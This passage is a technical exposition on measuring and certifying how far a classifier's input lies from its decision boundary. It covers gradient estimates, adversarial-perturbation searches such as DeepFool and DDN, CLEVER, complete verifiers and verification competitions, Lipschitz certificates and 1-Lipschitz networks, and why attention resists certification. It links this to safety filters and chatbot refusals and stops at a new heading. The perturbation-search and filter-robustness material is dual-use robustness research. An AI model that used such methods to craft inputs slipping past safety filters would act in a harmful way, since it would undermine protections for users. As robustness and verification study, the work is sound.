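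The estimate can fail when the boundary is curved. Let $g(x)=\|x\|^2-1$ in the plane, so the boundary is the circle of radius 1. At $(0.5,\,0)$ the score is −0.75 and the gradient has length 1, so the estimate is 0.75, but the true distance is 0.5. At $(0.1,\,0)$ the score is −0.99 and the gradient has length 0.2, so the estimate is 4.95, but the true distance is 0.9. At the centre the gradient is zero and the estimate is infinite.

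The first-order estimate is too large inside the circle but too small outside it, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. At $(2,0)$, for example, the estimate is 0.75 and the true distance is 1. At distance $r$ from the centre, the estimate equals the true distance times $(1+r)/(2r)$, which is close to 1 near the circle. At $r=0.9$ it is less than 6 percent too large.

The estimate also depends on the form of the score. The function $\|x\|-1$ has the same boundary, but its slope is 1 everywhere except at the centre, so the estimate is exact. (Some researchers design classifiers with this property, called signed distance classifiers.) Converting the score to a probability makes the estimate worse, so the raw score is the safer choice. The probe's score of 20 corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-20})$, which is so close to 1 that small changes to the input barely affect it. Applying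 the formula to this probability, with a threshold of 0.5, gives a distance of about 49 million instead of 4.

### Searching for the nearest flip

A simple improvement is to step from $x$ along the gradient line until the decision changes, then find the crossing point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. On the circle, this finds the correct distance from both starting points. In general, it finds the nearest crossing on that line, but the boundary may be closer in another direction.

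DeepFool, a method from 2016, recomputes the gradient as it goes. From the current point $x_k$ it steps to where the first-order estimate puts the boundary:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\frac{g(x_k)}{\|\nabla g(x_k)\|^2}\,\nabla g(x_k).$$

If there are several rival labels, DeepFool does the calculation for each and steps towards the nearest. It stops as soon as the label changes, usually after about three steps. In the circle example, the first step from $(0.5,\,0)$ lands at $(1.25,\,0)$, outside the circle, so DeepFool stops there. This shows only that the distance to the boundary is at most 0.75.

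Later methods search more thoroughly for the smallest change that flips the label. Penalty methods minimize the size of the change plus a penalty for failing to flip the label, and repeat the search with many weights on the penalty. ALMA adjusts the weight during a single search. Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN) looks for a flip at a fixed distance from the input, then shrinks the distance if it finds one and enlarges it if not. All of these methods return upper bounds on the distance to the decision boundary.

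*On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Estimation Error* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) compares several methods on images fairly close to the boundary. The table gives the average distance each method found for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

| Method | Passes through the model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
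| Line search along the gradient | about 17 per rival label | 1.467 | 0.483 |
| DeepFool | 2 to 3 per rival label | 1.526 | 0.346 |
| DDN | 1,000 | 1.287 | 0.338 |
| Penalty method | 30,000 to 51,000 | 1.198 | 0.289 |
| Shortest found by the last three | | 1.172 | 0.283 |

DeepFool's distances were on average 30 percent longer than those in the bottom row for the digits and 22 percent longer for the photographs. The bottom row is also an upper bound, although Brau and colleagues treat it as the ground truth, so the true averages may be lower still.

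### When a line search gives a lower bound

The line search did poorly on the photographs, but it has an advantage over the other methods: Brau and colleagues proved a limit on its error. Let $d$ be the true distance and $t$ the distance to the first crossing along the gradient line. Since the crossing is on the boundary, $d\le t$. The theorem says that for every factor $\rho$ between $\sqrt2$ and 2 there is a radius $\sigma$ such that

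$$\frac{t}{\rho}\le d\le t$$

for every input within $\sigma$ of the boundary.

The proof deals with two sources of error. The gradient at $x$ may differ in direction from the gradient at the nearest boundary point, and the boundary may curve away from the line. Both errors shrink near the boundary, because a smooth surface is nearly flat at small scales. The theorem therefore assumes that $g$ is smooth, that its gradient is nonzero everywhere on the boundary (a condition Lezeau and Lotz also impose), and that the boundary does not extend to infinity.

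If we knew $\sigma$, $t/\rho$ would be a certificate for every input with $t<\sigma$, and computing it would take about 17 passes per rival label. Brau and colleagues derive a value of $\sigma$ that is guaranteed to be small enough. Their formula works best with $\rho\approx1.461$, where it gives about 0.135 times the smallest gradient length near the boundary, divided by the largest second derivative there. For the circle this is about 0.12, which is very cautious, since the line search is exact from every point except the centre. Nobody has a practical way to compute the two extremes for a neural network, and many networks are not smooth.

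Brau and colleagues therefore estimated $\sigma$ from data. Among 60 percent of the test images, they found those for which $t/\rho$ exceeded the best known distance to the boundary, and used the smallest of those distances as the estimate. The estimates were 0.59 for the digits, 0.13 for the photographs, 0.08 for pictures of clothing and 0.58 for traffic signs. Only a minority of the images lie within these distances of the boundary, for example 970 of the 8,775 digits in the comparison.

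Within the estimated radii, $t/\rho$ exceeded the best known distance for 8 of 3,282 images across the four datasets. The rate on new images is probably somewhat higher, because most of these images were also used to set the radius. Some failures may also have gone unnoticed, since the best known distance can be longer than the true distance. Still, $t/\rho$ is a very good estimate for the computation it takes. It is not a certificate, because even one failure shows that the estimated radius was too large.

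### Sampling the slope

The steepest slope near the input also gives a lower bound on the distance. If the slope is at most $L$ within a radius $R$ of the input, then $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance there, so no change smaller than $|g(x)|/L$ can flip the decision, provided $|g(x)|/L \le R$. In the circle example, the steepest slope within 0.5 of the point $(0.5,\,0)$ is 2, so the bound is $0.75/2=0.375$, which is below the true distance of 0.5. The first-order estimate was too large because it used the slope at the starting point, which is only 1.

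$L$ is difficult to find. Lipschitz certification relies on a bound proved from the network's weights, while the CLEVER score, from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), uses an estimate from sampling. The algorithm draws batches of random points within distance $R$ of the input, computes the length of the gradient at each point, and keeps the largest value in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima and uses the distribution's finite upper endpoint as the estimate of $L$. The score is the margin divided by this estimate, or $R$ if that is smaller.

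Sampling can miss a small steep region. For example, a model's score might depend on one number, start at 1 for $x=0$ and fall with a slope of 0.1, except between 0.2 and 0.2001, where it drops by 2. The boundary is then about 0.2 away. If we draw 1,000 random points between −1 and 1, there is a 95 percent chance that none lands in that strip. Every sampled slope is then 0.1, and the estimated distance is 1, the largest value that $R=1$ allows. The statistical fit doesn't help, because it extrapolates only from the sampled slopes.

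More samples would solve the problem in one dimension but not in thousands. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 coordinates. Only a fraction $2^{-3072}$ of the points within distance $R$ of such an image are within $R/2$, so uniform sampling will in practice never test that inner region. If the samples miss the steepest slope, the estimate of $L$ may be too low, which makes the estimated distance too large.

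In the comparison by Brau and colleagues, CLEVER's supposed lower bound exceeded the best known distance for between 32 and 67 percent of the images, depending on the dataset. They allowed CLEVER only 20 gradient evaluations per label, to match the computation their own method needed, whereas the recommended number is 512,000. The result shows that CLEVER can be badly wrong with a small sample, but not how well it performs with the recommended one.

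Some defences also make the gradient misleading. For example, if a system rounds each pixel before classifying an image, tiny changes to the image usually have no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the distance looks enormous. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replaces such steps with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients. The paper also gives a version of the score for functions with second derivatives, though both versions are still estimates.

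### Complete verification

A verifier is a program that takes a model, an input and a radius, and tries to prove that no change within the radius flips the decision. Given enough time, a complete verifier always returns a proof or a counterexample. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a complete verifier can therefore be used to find the distance by bisection. A proof at radius $r$ gives a lower bound of $r$ on the distance, and a counterexample gives an upper bound. The next query uses a radius halfway between the two bounds. After ten queries, the gap is about a thousandth of its original size.

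*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) bounded the distance to the decision boundary for a network that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. For one input, the verifier took 24 seconds to find a change of at most 0.05 per coordinate that altered the advice, and 609 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.025 per coordinate would alter it. The boundary distance for that input, in the maximum norm, is therefore between 0.025 and 0.05. Larger radii make proofs harder. For another input, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and four hours at 0.1.

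Complete verification is possible because these networks are built from simple units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once we know which units are on (passing a number through) and which are off, the network is a linear function, and we can answer the question exactly with linear programming. But the aircraft networks have 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, on-off patterns, too many to check one by one.

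Reluplex avoids trying most combinations of unit states. It splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to, and uses the results to work out limits on the other units. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10 percent of the units, the limits determined the state of all the rest.

This is not guaranteed to work for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every network would also quickly solve a huge class of other hard problems, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

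One of those problems is satisfiability, which is deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. One can build a ReLU network with one input per variable that can reach a certain output exactly when such a setting exists, so verifying the network amounts to solving the logic problem. However, NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify.

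### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Verification has become much faster since Reluplex. One property of the aircraft networks states that the score for "clear of conflict" never exceeds a fixed limit when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks, in 2.7 hours each on average, and timed out on the other four. In the 2026 verification competition, three tools settled all 186 queries about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per query, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, finished many of them in about two seconds each.

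The competition is held every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 teams and 25 sets of test problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets. The runner-up was a verifier that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

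The best tools enclose the output of each ReLU between straight lines, which quickly gives a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If this bound is positive, the decision cannot flip. Otherwise, the tools split a unit into its on and off cases and compute tighter bounds for each. A deliberately simple entry that never split units proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. A verifier that doesn't split units needs less compute, and any bound it proves is still a certificate, but the certified radius may be much smaller than the true distance.

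The next table shows how many queries α,β-CROWN settled, by proof or counterexample, on six kinds of network.

| Network | Parameters | Time limit per query | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
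| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network has a perfect result partly because some of its queries allow changes to only a single pixel. The transformers are tiny, but their attention mechanism is harder to bound than a ReLU, and their designers kept them shallow and narrow so that verifiers might succeed. For the transformers and the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, the designers removed the queries that a basic method could prove, so the success rate on ordinary images would be higher.

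The sentence filters come closest to a chatbot's safety decisions. One dataset contains questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other contains medical queries. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a small network with 128 ReLUs then classifies a 30-coordinate version of the vector. Each verification problem uses the smallest box that contains the vectors of a sentence's generated rewordings. The verifier had to show that the network gives every point in the box the correct label.

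α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may be a vector that no sentence produces, so it does not show that a user could fool the filter. A proof covers every rewording whose vector falls in the box, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it. The language model that produces the vectors is not part of the proof.

Verification can take a long time even for networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of six such image classifiers on 10,000 images each, where each query checked one radius around one image and had a limit of 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, which used about 35 days of computing in total. For one of the networks, 14 percent of the queries ran out of time. Finding the distance by bisection would take several such queries per image.

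Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in Larsen's study of refusals, has about 100,000 times as many parameters as the largest vision transformer in the competition, which included no text-generating language models. For a refusal by a model of that size, an evaluator can estimate the distance to the decision boundary and find upper bounds on it, but computing it exactly is far beyond the demonstrated ability of these tools.

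Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such failure, and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, had 94. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, far more than α,β-CROWN, but it had made ten errors on other benchmarks. A false proof would probably go unnoticed on the transformer benchmark, because its designers had removed the queries for which they could find a counterexample. The organizers hope to eventually require proofs that independent software can check.

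### The cost compared with numerical analysis

Numerical analysts have a milder version of the same problem. Higham explains in *What Is a Condition Number?* that computing a condition number usually takes about as much computation as solving the problem itself, and researchers have put much effort into faster estimates and bounds. A neural network's verdict takes one evaluation of the model, but the time needed to find the exact boundary distance can grow exponentially with the number of units. Of the methods above, only the first-order estimate takes a similar amount of computation to the verdict.

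Higham also points out that for many problems, the condition number of the condition number is roughly the condition number itself. Something similar holds for decisions, because a small change to the input can change the boundary distance by up to the same amount. If the decision condition number is 50, the boundary distance is 2 percent of the input's size, so a 1 percent error in the input can put the distance between 1 and 3 percent. The condition number is then between about 33 and 100. That range is imprecise, but the decision is fragile at every value in it.

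## Certifying a decision with a Lipschitz constant

Unlike CLEVER, which samples the slope and can miss steep regions, Lipschitz certification proves a limit on the slope from the network's weights. A function $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\|F(x)-F(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

for every pair of inputs. As Brau and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a verdict that ever changes cannot satisfy this condition, because it jumps at the boundary. The scores behind the verdict can satisfy it, and that is enough for a certificate.

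### From the margin to a distance

As before, write $g$ for a filter's score minus its threshold. If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, the slope argument behind CLEVER holds at every distance from the input, so no change shorter than $|g(x)|/L$ can flip the decision. This lower bound on the boundary distance gives an upper bound on the decision condition number:

$$\mathrm{dist}(x,\Sigma)\ge\frac{|g(x)|}{L},\qquad C(x)\le\frac{L\,\|x\|}{|g(x)|}.$$

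For a linear probe, $L$ is the length of the weight vector and both bounds are exact.

With several labels, the margin $M(x)$ is the gap between the winning score and its closest rival, and $L$ limits how far the whole vector of scores can move. The most efficient way to close the gap is to lower the winner and raise the rival by equal amounts. If the score vector moves a distance $s$ in this way, each of the two scores changes by $s/\sqrt2$ and the gap shrinks by $\sqrt2\,s$. The certificate is therefore

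$$\mathrm{dist}(x,\Sigma)\ge\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

If the winning score is 5, the closest rival scores 3 and $L=1$, no input change shorter than $2/\sqrt2\approx1.41$ can flip the decision. The factor $\sqrt2$ applies when we measure both inputs and scores in the Euclidean norm. In the maximum norm the factor is 2, because each of the two scores can then change by as much as $L$ times the size of the input change.

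The forward pass that produces the model's decision also gives the margin. Once $L$ is known, a certificate takes only that pass and one division, whereas a complete verifier may need hours. However, it is difficult to find an $L$ that is both valid and small.

### The slope near one input

Hein and Andriushchenko, in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, published the first certificate of this kind for individual inputs in 2017. They did not use a single constant for all inputs. Instead, they bounded the slope within a ball of radius $R$ around the input. If the classifier assigns label $c$ to $x$, no change shorter than

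$$\max_{R>0}\ \min\left\{\min_{j\ne c}\frac{F_c(x)-F_j(x)}{\max_{\|y-x\|\le R}\|\nabla F_c(y)-\nabla F_j(y)\|},\ R\right\}$$

can flip the decision. The formula has the same form as the CLEVER score, with a proven limit on the slope in place of an estimate. It needs no factor of $\sqrt2$, because the denominator is already the slope of the gap between the two scores. A larger ball allows a larger certificate but may contain steeper places, so the best $R$ is a compromise.

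In the circle example from the previous section, $g(x)=\|x\|^2-1$, the input is $(0.5,\,0)$, and the true distance to the boundary is 0.5. The steepest slope within $R$ of the input is $1+2R$, so the certificate is the smaller of $0.75/(1+2R)$ and $R$. The largest distance this method can certify is about 0.41, where the two are equal. A global constant would certify nothing, because the slope of $\|x\|^2$ grows without limit as $x$ moves away from the origin.

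Even when a global constant exists, it can give a much weaker certificate than a local one. Hein and Andriushchenko explain that an ideal robust classifier has nearly constant scores over large regions and sharp transitions between them. The sharpest transition determines the global constant, however far it is from the input. In their tests on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, the global certificates were on average between 13 and 69 percent as large as the local ones, depending on the dataset and training method.

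A certificate can also be too loose to show which of two models is more robust. Hein and Andriushchenko tested kernel classifiers, which score an input by its similarity to the training examples, on handwritten digits. With standard training, an attack needed changes of average length 1.91, while the average certificate was 0.058. Adding a training penalty on differences between the gradients of the scores raised the average attack length to 3.12 but lowered the average certificate to 0.045. The classifier that was harder to attack therefore had the smaller average certificate. Hein and Andriushchenko attribute the small certificates to their bound on the slope, which treats each pair of training examples separately and assumes the worst for each.

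### Multiplying the layers

Bounding the local slope of a deep network is hard, because the number of paths through the layers grows quickly. A simpler method is to bound each layer and multiply. If one function magnifies changes by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, together they magnify changes by at most 6. For a linear layer, the Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is also the norm of the matrix. ReLUs have constant 1. For a plain network of linear layers and ReLUs, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, therefore give the bound

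$$L\le\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_K\|.$$

The bound is always valid but can be very loose. Suppose a network has two linear layers. The first maps $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(10x_1,\,0.1x_2)$, and the second takes the dot product with $(0.1,\,10)$. Together they compute $x_1+x_2$, whose Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt2$. If the score is $\sqrt2$ above the threshold, the boundary is exactly 1 away. But the layers' norms are 10 and about 10, so their product is about 100 and the certified radius is only $\sqrt2/100\approx0.014$.

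The product is so large because it is how much a change would grow if both layers magnified it as much as they can. In fact, the first layer magnifies changes in $x_1$ and the second shrinks them, and the reverse happens to changes in $x_2$. The bound on the decision condition number is too large by the same factor of 71.

The certificate also depends on how the function is written. The identity matrix followed by $(1,1)$ computes the same score, but its product of norms is $\sqrt2$, which is the exact Lipschitz constant. In any ReLU network, we can multiply all the weights and the offset going into a unit by 10 and divide the weights coming out of it by 10. This leaves every output the same but may change the product of norms.

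Depth makes the problem worse. A residual block adds the output of some layers to their input, computing $x+\phi(x)$, and the general bound for its Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the constant of $\phi$. If each $\phi$ has constant 1, the bound for 20 blocks in a row is $2^{20}$, or about a million. Overestimates for single layers also multiply. Luo and colleagues found that earlier papers gave the constant of the sigmoid function as 1, when the exact value is ¼. With five sigmoid layers, using 1 instead of ¼ makes the certified radius 1,024 times smaller.

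### Networks built to be 1-Lipschitz

Because the bound is so loose for ordinary networks, researchers design networks for which it is tight. The usual choice is a 1-Lipschitz network, in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The whole network then has a constant of at most 1, however deep it is.

Brau and colleagues compare a 1-Lipschitz network with an ordinary one, ResNet-56, around a single small photograph. ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network's margin is only 0.34, 30 times smaller, but that margin gives a certified radius of about 0.24, so the boundary is more than three times as far away.

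A weight matrix with a tiny norm would satisfy the constraint, but a stack of such layers would shrink the differences between inputs until the margins were too small to be useful. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Their singular values are all 1, so they magnify no direction more than another, and the mismatch in the two-layer example can't occur.

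There are three common ways to train with orthogonal weights:

- **A penalty in the training loss** pushes each matrix towards orthogonality. It is simple, but the result is only approximately orthogonal, so a certificate still needs the actual norms.
- **A formula** converts unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix. For any square matrix $\theta$, for example, the matrix exponential of $\theta-\theta^{\top}$ is orthogonal. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust $\theta$.
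- **A modified optimizer** starts from orthogonal matrices and moves only along the set of such matrices, much as a ship moves along the surface of the earth.

The activation functions matter too. A ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it sets negative numbers to zero, which discards the differences between them. Many designs instead sort small groups of numbers or take absolute values, which preserves the gradient's length.

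In principle, a 1-Lipschitz filter can produce any set of yes-or-no verdicts. Any filter's score can be replaced with the distance to its boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This keeps every verdict off the boundary the same, and the new score is 1-Lipschitz because a step of length $s$ changes the distance by at most $s$. Brau and colleagues also cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any single 1-Lipschitz score on a bounded region as closely as desired. Whether this extends to networks with several scores is an open question. The loss of accuracy therefore arises in practice, when networks of limited size learn from limited data.

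Training must also produce large margins, or the certificates will be valid but their radii will be close to zero. One method penalizes every training example whose margin is below $\sqrt2\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the radius the designer wants to certify. More training data also raises certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 percent to certified accuracy.

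### Scores that equal the distance

For a 1-Lipschitz score $g$ with its threshold at zero, $|g(x)|$ is a lower bound on the boundary distance. It falls short wherever the score rises more slowly than one unit per unit of distance. A signed distance classifier aims to remove this gap. Its designers build it so that the gradient of the score has length 1. If they succeed, then

$$|g(x)|=\mathrm{dist}(x,\Sigma),\qquad C(x)=\frac{\|x\|}{|g(x)|},$$

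and one forward pass gives the exact decision condition number. A linear probe becomes a signed distance classifier if we divide its score by the length of its weight vector. The probe from earlier, with a score of 20 and a weight vector of length 5, then has a score of 4, which is its distance to the boundary.

For curved boundaries, a gradient of length 1 guarantees that the score's absolute value equals the distance to the boundary only near the boundary. Suppose the input is a single number, and the score rises with slope 1 from 0 at $x=0$ to 2 at $x=2$, falls to 1 at $x=3$, then rises again. The slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the two corners. But at $x=3$ the score is 1, while the nearest boundary point, $x=0$, is 3 away. The score is still a valid certificate there because the function is 1-Lipschitz, but it is not the exact distance. An evaluator who wants to report an exact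 condition number therefore has to check that the equality holds at the input in question, for instance by stepping a distance $|g(x)|$ against the gradient and confirming that the score there is zero.

### The price in accuracy

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) reported that by January 2026 they had trained 1-Lipschitz networks with one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Earlier Lipschitz-based networks mostly had fewer than 100 million parameters.

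Each block of LipNeXt multiplies the features at every position in the image by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them one position up, down, left or right, multiplies again, and takes absolute values of three quarters of them. The shifts replace convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring positions. Hu and colleagues proved that if image edges wrap around, a convolution of one channel preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0 to 62.2 percent.

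The optimizer uses a short approximation to the matrix exponential, which is accurate because each training step is small. Once per pass through the data, it replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier 1-Lipschitz or Lipschitz-controlled designs.

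| Radius | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| 36/255 | BRONet, trained with extra generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| 36/255 | LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| 1 | LipNeXt | 1 billion | 40.2% | 21.1% |
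| 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Ordinary ImageNet classifiers have exceeded 80 percent accuracy for years, so certification greatly reduces clean accuracy. Aiming for the larger radius lowers it by another 16 points. Going from one to two billion parameters added only about one point of certified accuracy at each radius. At 36/255, the largest LipNeXt is just half a point ahead of a BRONet with 86 million parameters and extra training images. The clearest progress is at radius 1, where certified accuracy rose by 8 points over LiResNet.

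The certified radii are also small. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so changing one colour channel of one pixel from darkest to brightest is already a change of length 1. A change of length 1 spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels moves each value by about two thirds of one brightness level. A uniformly mid-grey image of that size has length 194. A certified radius of 1 therefore only guarantees that the image's decision condition number is at most 194, and a radius of 36/255 only guarantees that it is at most about 1,370.

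Certification reduces accuracy less on CIFAR-10, where images are smaller and there are only 10 labels. With generated images added to the training set, the best LipNeXt reached 92.7 percent clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 81.7 percent at radius 36/255 and 55.8 percent at 108/255. There is still a trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. Without extra images, an older design called AOL had higher certified accuracy at 108/255 than a larger LipNeXt (49.0 percent against 43.3) but lower clean accuracy (71.6 percent against 85.0).

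Signed distance classifiers must satisfy a stricter condition on the gradient than other 1-Lipschitz networks, so they probably lose at least as much accuracy.

All of these certificates require $L$ to be an upper bound on the slope. The power method, a standard way to find the norm of a matrix, repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a vector until the vector points in the direction of greatest stretching. Brau and colleagues warn that if the method stops early, its estimate is too low. For $\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$ and a starting vector with equal coordinates, the first estimate is 7.07 instead of 10, which would make the certified radius 41 percent too large. They also describe exploitable errors that other researchers found in the code of GloRo, a well-known certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42 percent of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even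 though attacks within that radius succeeded.

### Why attention is a problem

LipNeXt contains no attention layers, which transformers use to combine information from different tokens or image patches. Standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. The weights depend on dot products between tokens, so the input determines both the weights and the vectors being averaged.

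A small example shows why this makes the slope unbounded. Let the input be three tokens, each a single number: $x_1=0$, $x_2=a$ and $x_3=-a$. If all the layer's own weights are 1, its output at the first position is

$$\frac{\sum_j x_j\,e^{x_1x_j}}{\sum_j e^{x_1x_j}}.$$

With $x_1=0$, the three tokens have equal weight and the output is 0. Raising $x_1$ to a small number $h$ increases the weight on $a$ and decreases the weight on $-a$, each by an amount roughly proportional to $ha$. Because these weights multiply numbers of size $a$, the output changes by about $(1+2a^2)h/3$. The slope is 67 for $a=10$ and 6,667 for $a=100$. It grows without bound as $a$ increases, so no single Lipschitz constant works for every $a$.

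As with the circle, a local constant still exists, and a real language model's inputs are limited because the embedding table is finite and prompts have a maximum length. But the bound on the constant can be large. One bound that Luo and colleagues cite grows with the square of the input's norm and with $n(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, $n(n+1)$ alone is about a million. Later researchers have tightened the dependence on $n$, but the bounds still grow with the length of the prompt and the size of its vectors.

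Transformers usually apply layer normalization to each token's vector before attention, which limits the vector's size. But layer normalization divides by the standard deviation of the vector's coordinates. If the coordinates are nearly equal, the divisor is close to zero and tiny differences become large. In practice, programmers add a small constant to the divisor, which keeps the slope finite, though it can still be large.

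Some researchers have changed the architecture by replacing the dot product with a negative squared distance or a cosine similarity, and layer normalization with a version that only subtracts the average. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer that has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they conclude that these designs are more useful for stabilizing training than for certification. Therefore, no useful certificate of this kind exists for a chatbot's decision to refuse a request.

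The method can work for smaller text classifiers without attention. The researchers who pointed out the problem with boxes around text also developed a Lipschitz certificate for edits. They extended the Levenshtein distance to the sequences of vectors inside a network and bounded how much each layer can change that distance. According to Brau and colleagues, a single forward pass then certifies a number of edits instead of a Euclidean radius.

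### The condition number of a weight matrix

Other research tries to make networks robust by lowering the condition numbers of their weight matrices. This is a different goal from lowering the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying a weight matrix $W$ by 10 raises the layer's Lipschitz constant tenfold but leaves $\kappa(W)$, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, unchanged.

For an invertible layer $y=Wx$, the condition number limits how much a relative change can grow:

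$$\frac{\|\delta y\|}{\|y\|}\le\kappa(W)\,\frac{\|\delta x\|}{\|x\|}.$$

The worst case occurs when the matrix shrinks the input and stretches the change. For example, $\mathrm{diag}(10,\,0.1)$ has condition number 100 and turns $(0,1)$ into $(0,\,0.1)$. Adding 0.01 to the input's first coordinate changes the input by 1 percent but changes the output by 0.1, which is as large as the original output. Later layers then receive a change as large as the original signal, so ill-conditioned weights plausibly make attacks easier.

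Sinha, Singh and Krishnamurthy proposed this explanation in 2018. They added a training penalty that pushes weight matrices towards orthogonality, which improved accuracy under attack on images of handwritten digits and clothing. In 2023, Savostianova and colleagues applied a similar idea to networks with low-rank weight matrices, which save memory and computation. They found that ordinary low-rank training lets some singular values grow large and makes networks easier to attack. Their method keeps the factors of each matrix approximately orthonormal, and it improved robustness without reducing accuracy on unattacked inputs.

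*Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies pruning, which deletes most of a network's weights to make it smaller. Moderate pruning can lower the Lipschitz constant, but heavy pruning can fill whole rows or columns of a weight matrix with zeros, which makes the matrix's condition number infinite. Feng and colleagues deleted 90 or 95 percent of the weights and trained the rest on attacked images, with an added penalty on the size of each weight matrix. The table shows the accuracy of a network with 36.5 million parameters on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

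| Weights deleted | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49.9% | 54.1% |
| 95% | 45.6% | 53.5% |

The gains are substantial, but they do not certify any decision, since a stronger attack might succeed on more images. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better conditioning. The penalty is the sum over layers of $\log(\tau+\|W\|_F^2)$, where $\tau$ is a small constant and $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Penalizing that sum limits the largest singular value but does not raise the smallest. For example, halving every weight lowers the penalty without changing the condition number. Feng and colleagues measured lower condition numbers during training, but a smaller Lipschitz constant could also explain the better accuracy. Orthogonality penalties are ambiguous in the same way, because they control both the largest singular value and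 the condition number.

Feng and colleagues also give the theorem $L/(2\|W\|)\le\kappa(W)$, where $L$ is the local Lipschitz constant of the gap between two scores and $\kappa(W)$ is the condition number of $W$. For a single linear layer, the left side is at most $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$, by the same argument that produced the factor $\sqrt2$ in the certificate. A matrix condition number is never below 1, so the inequality holds whatever the value of $\kappa(W)$ and doesn't show that lowering it makes a decision more robust.

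A perfectly conditioned matrix can leave an input very close to the decision boundary. A two-label classifier that uses the identity matrix has scores $x_1$ and $x_2$ and a matrix condition number of 1, the lowest possible. The input $(1,\,0.99)$ has a margin of 0.01 and lies about 0.007 from the boundary, so its decision condition number is 199. If the classifier uses $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.01)$ instead, the matrix condition number rises to 100, but the input $(1,0)$ has scores 1 and 0, lies almost exactly 1 from the boundary, and has a decision condition number of about 1.

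The matrix condition number is the same for every input, but the distance to the decision boundary depends on the input. Good conditioning may help training produce larger distances on average, but an evaluator still has to find or bound the distance for each decision.

### Flagging inputs close to the boundary

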